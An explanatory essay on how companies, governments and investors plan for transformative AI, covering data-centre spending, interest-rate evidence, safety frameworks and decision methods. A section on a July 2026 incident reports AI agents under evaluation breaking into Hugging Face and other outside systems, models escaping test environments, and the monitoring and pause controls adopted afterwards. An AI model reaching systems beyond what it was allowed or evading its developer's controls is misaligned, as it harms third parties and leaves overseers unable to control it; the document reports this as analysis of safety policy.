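People can answer a survey about AI without changing anything they do. Vinge predicted that the prospect of superhuman intelligence would loom over human affairs. If he was right, people should be spending money and making rules because of it. By late 2026, a fairly small group is doing so on an enormous scale.

### Who is planning on it

The largest plans are for data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

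This spending now exceeds what some of the companies earn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays Financial Times figures on the free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Their combined total fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to a shortfall of $45.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities to help pay for the spending. Shareholders reacted badly to the quarterly results, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

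A company can spend this much without expecting a transition. To make a 10% annual return on $730 billion of equipment that lasts five years, the four companies would need to earn about $193 billion a year from it after running costs, which is less than 0.2% of world output. A popular product might earn that without changing society much. But if they spend as much every year for five years, they will need nearly $1 trillion a year, and it is harder to see where that would come from unless AI does a lot of the world's work.

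The developers' safety policies are more direct evidence, because they name the abilities the developers expect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 version covers models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, help hackers, or improve themselves and escape human control. By August 2026 all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

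Governments have also begun to plan. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", accompanied by an executive order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026 and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027.

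If a president signs accords about superintelligence, the idea has clearly become commonplace. It is less clear that he is making plans around it, because a government confident of a transition within a few years would probably want rules it could enforce.

### Firms that carry on as before

Most firms buy AI as they buy other software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new technology affects the economy only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. They cite survey evidence that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since, so these figures are a poor guide to 2026, but the gap between trying AI and reorganising work around it is probably more durable.

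Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity. At first, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. An owner who had bought the large motor was using electricity but hadn't planned for an electrified economy. Similarly, a firm that pays for chatbot subscriptions may be using AI without having planned for an economy transformed by it.

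Banks still offer 30-year mortgages, and workers still save for pensions they will draw in the 2050s. Investors who lend for that long have to form some view of what the world will be like when they are repaid.

### What long-term interest rates imply

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this fact to work out whether investors expect transformative AI. Their argument is about real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and it has five steps:

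1. Somebody who expects to be far richer in twenty years has less reason to save today.
2. Somebody who expects to be dead in twenty years has less reason to save too.
3. When people save less and try to borrow more, the real interest rate rises.
4. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or, if it went badly enough, kill them.
5. So if investors expected it within the life of a long-term bond, long-term real rates would be high.

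Economists write the relationship as the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady, and ρ covers impatience and the risk of death. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the real rate is 3% if growth is 2% a year, and 31% if growth is 30%, a common benchmark for transformative AI.

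Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI for decades, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

The calculation above treats growth as certain. To allow for doubt, suppose that after a transition a saved dollar would be worth almost nothing to its owner, because she would be either extremely rich or dead. A bond that matures in *T* years is then useful to her only if no transition comes first. If she thinks a transition has probability *p*, she will want extra interest each year of about:

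$$\text{extra interest} = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance of a transition before the bond matures | Extra interest on a 10-year bond | Extra interest on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect a transition within ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect one within thirty. An investor who shared the view of FRI's experts, roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, would want about two extra percentage points of interest if AGI had this effect. Economists would struggle to distinguish that increase from the effects of changes in government borrowing or the age of the population.

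The historical evidence that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth is decent, but the evidence that they rise when people expect a higher risk of death is thin. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Their evidence on the risk of death comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed, rather than from cases where everyone faced the same risk. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

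### Objections and later tests

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI leads to a treatment for ageing in 2045, people may want to save for it, which would push interest rates down.

Another objection is that the gains may go to a few people, so everybody else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues answer that asset prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who expect to become rich should matter most to prices. This answer holds if the future winners already own a lot and behave as the theory assumes. Betting against the market also has limited appeal, because an investor who bets on higher rates profits only if other investors change their minds while she can still enjoy the money.

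*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most informative test so far. It examines US government bond yields around the release of new models, and its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI models between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if investors took each release as a sign that transformative AI was nearer. Instead, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and were still lower about six weeks later.

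Andrews and Farboodi then separated the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was significant only around releases that moved the date earlier. They also checked that the pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 2, the average fall means that investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or that they cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, calls the pattern a puzzle and doubts that investors were becoming gloomier about growth. The paper's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, is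 that AI could improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and so let it borrow at lower rates.

Yields may also fall because AI profits go to wealthy people who already save much of their income and will buy more safe bonds. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) extended the test to openly available models and reports that yields rose when developers released those and fell when they released closed ones. This pattern fits the wealthy-saver explanation fairly well, since the profits from a closed model go to fewer owners, but it could fit others.

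These results make low interest rates weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 that investors don't take transformative AI seriously. If news of faster AI progress can lower yields, investors might take it seriously and still accept a low rate. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, but long-term American yields did not fall over those three years, so either the falls faded or something else pushed yields back up. Still, an investor who thought a transition was more likely than not within ten years would have little reason to lend for ten years at 1.6%. But low rates, like bond prices before 1914, don't show exactly how likely investors thought the event was.

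### A plan meets the breach of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August said that the agents had also got into other outside systems, and that staff had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

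According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

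The breach was only one reason for the longer pauses. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it says played no part in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) points out that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. This part of the plan worked roughly as written. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, though its own account lists the breach first among the causes.

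OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event. The 2025 framework covered models that escape human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, which happened two months later.

OpenAI's rules depended on details that it had not foreseen. It tied the pause to a Critical level of ability, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The agents that broke into Hugging Face therefore ran on models that OpenAI had never rated Critical. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on advanced training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it thought were the riskiest, and some other work with tools went unmonitored. The breach happened during an evaluation, the stage when developers try to find out whether a model is dangerous.

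Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods, which a limited number of staff used internally. It failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Other developers found similar problems once they looked. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests.

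OpenAI then changed its rules to cover what it had missed. Automatic monitoring now applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the old document dates from 2023, when its critical thresholds were still hypothetical.

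In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values, while admitting that current models don't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In November, it published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and external use. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

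The companies' December promises under the White House accord include controls to keep models from reaching digital systems "in unexpected ways". These controls are sensible, but they address a problem much like the July breach, and the next surprise may be of a different kind.

### Deciding before anyone knows the effects

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

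Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they can correct later instead of trying to forecast the harm. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and watching for signs that they were wrong. OpenAI's pauses fit this advice, since it could restart each piece of work when the controls were ready. The main objection is that a developer that waits loses ground to rivals, and the ability to reverse a decision may disappear without warning. In a hard takeoff, there might be no time to act after learning of the harm.

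### Choosing a plan that is rarely terrible

Robust decision-making is meant to make flexibility more systematic. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at RAND, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst uses a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. She looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan to address them, and tests it again. The method doesn't require agreement about which future is most likely.

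One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan available for that future. Suppose a government has a fixed budget for AI safety. A detailed plan spends it all on supervising the company that forecasters expect to lead. A general plan spends it on inspectors and incident investigators who can work with any developer. Every number here is invented, and higher results are better:

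| Course of events | Detailed plan: result | Detailed plan: regret | General plan: result | General plan: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected company leads the transition | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The transition comes from another developer | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| No transition for decades | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The detailed plan's worst regret is 50 and the general plan's is 20, so a cautious government would choose the general plan. That choice gives up 20 points if the forecasters are right about the leader. If the other two courses are equally likely, the detailed plan does better on average only when the forecasters are more than 60% likely to be right. Few forecasts of which company will lead deserve that much confidence, given how *AI 2027* overestimated its leader's advantage.

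Adding a new option can also change which of two existing plans has the smaller worst regret, even when nobody has learned anything new about either plan. Suppose an official proposes taking over the company expected to lead, a plan that would score 140 if that company led and zero otherwise. The general plan's worst regret rises to 60, because it now falls 60 points short of the best plan if that company leads. The detailed plan's worst regret stays at 50, so it becomes the cautious choice.

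The more basic objection is that the computer can only simulate the kinds of futures someone has programmed it to generate. A British planner in 2011 could have tested a pandemic plan against a thousand simulated influenza viruses without including one that spread like COVID-19. Robust decision-making helps when people disagree about the probabilities of outcomes they have thought of, but it helps much less with outcomes they haven't considered.

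### Preparing for an explosion, or for anything

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for more specific preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that does research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests would shrink to about five months, but parliaments and courts would work no faster.

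MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all of the resulting problems can be left to superintelligent advisers, because people will settle some of them before such advisers exist. For instance, a small group could use AI to take power permanently, or the first country able to reach the resources of other planets could claim them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start working now on rules for these cases and for how to treat digital minds.

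Rules for dividing up the solar system need details, so lawmakers writing them in 2027 would have to guess who will be able to go there and what they will want from it. A bad treaty could also be as hard to undo as a bad technology. Some of the other preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest depend much less on such guesses. Better tools for forecasting and advice, for example, would be useful to officials in almost any transition, or if none happened.

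Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion, but they still want governments to prepare. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. A government might strengthen power stations' and hospitals' defences against hackers, require companies to report incidents, and hire officials who understand AI. They prefer this to restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers. If only a few companies have the best models, one company's mistake can affect everyone who depends on it, and people outside those companies get less practice in dealing with the technology.

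Resilience would have helped in July 2026 even if nobody had guessed that agents would attack an AI company during a test. Hugging Face could recover, and developers could learn from the attack. The main objection to relying on resilience is that people learn from harm only when they survive it with enough power to act. If AI systems took permanent control, or helped somebody release a pathogen that killed most people, there would be no second chance. Governments need measures against such dangers that work the first time, so somebody has to identify at least the kind of event in advance.
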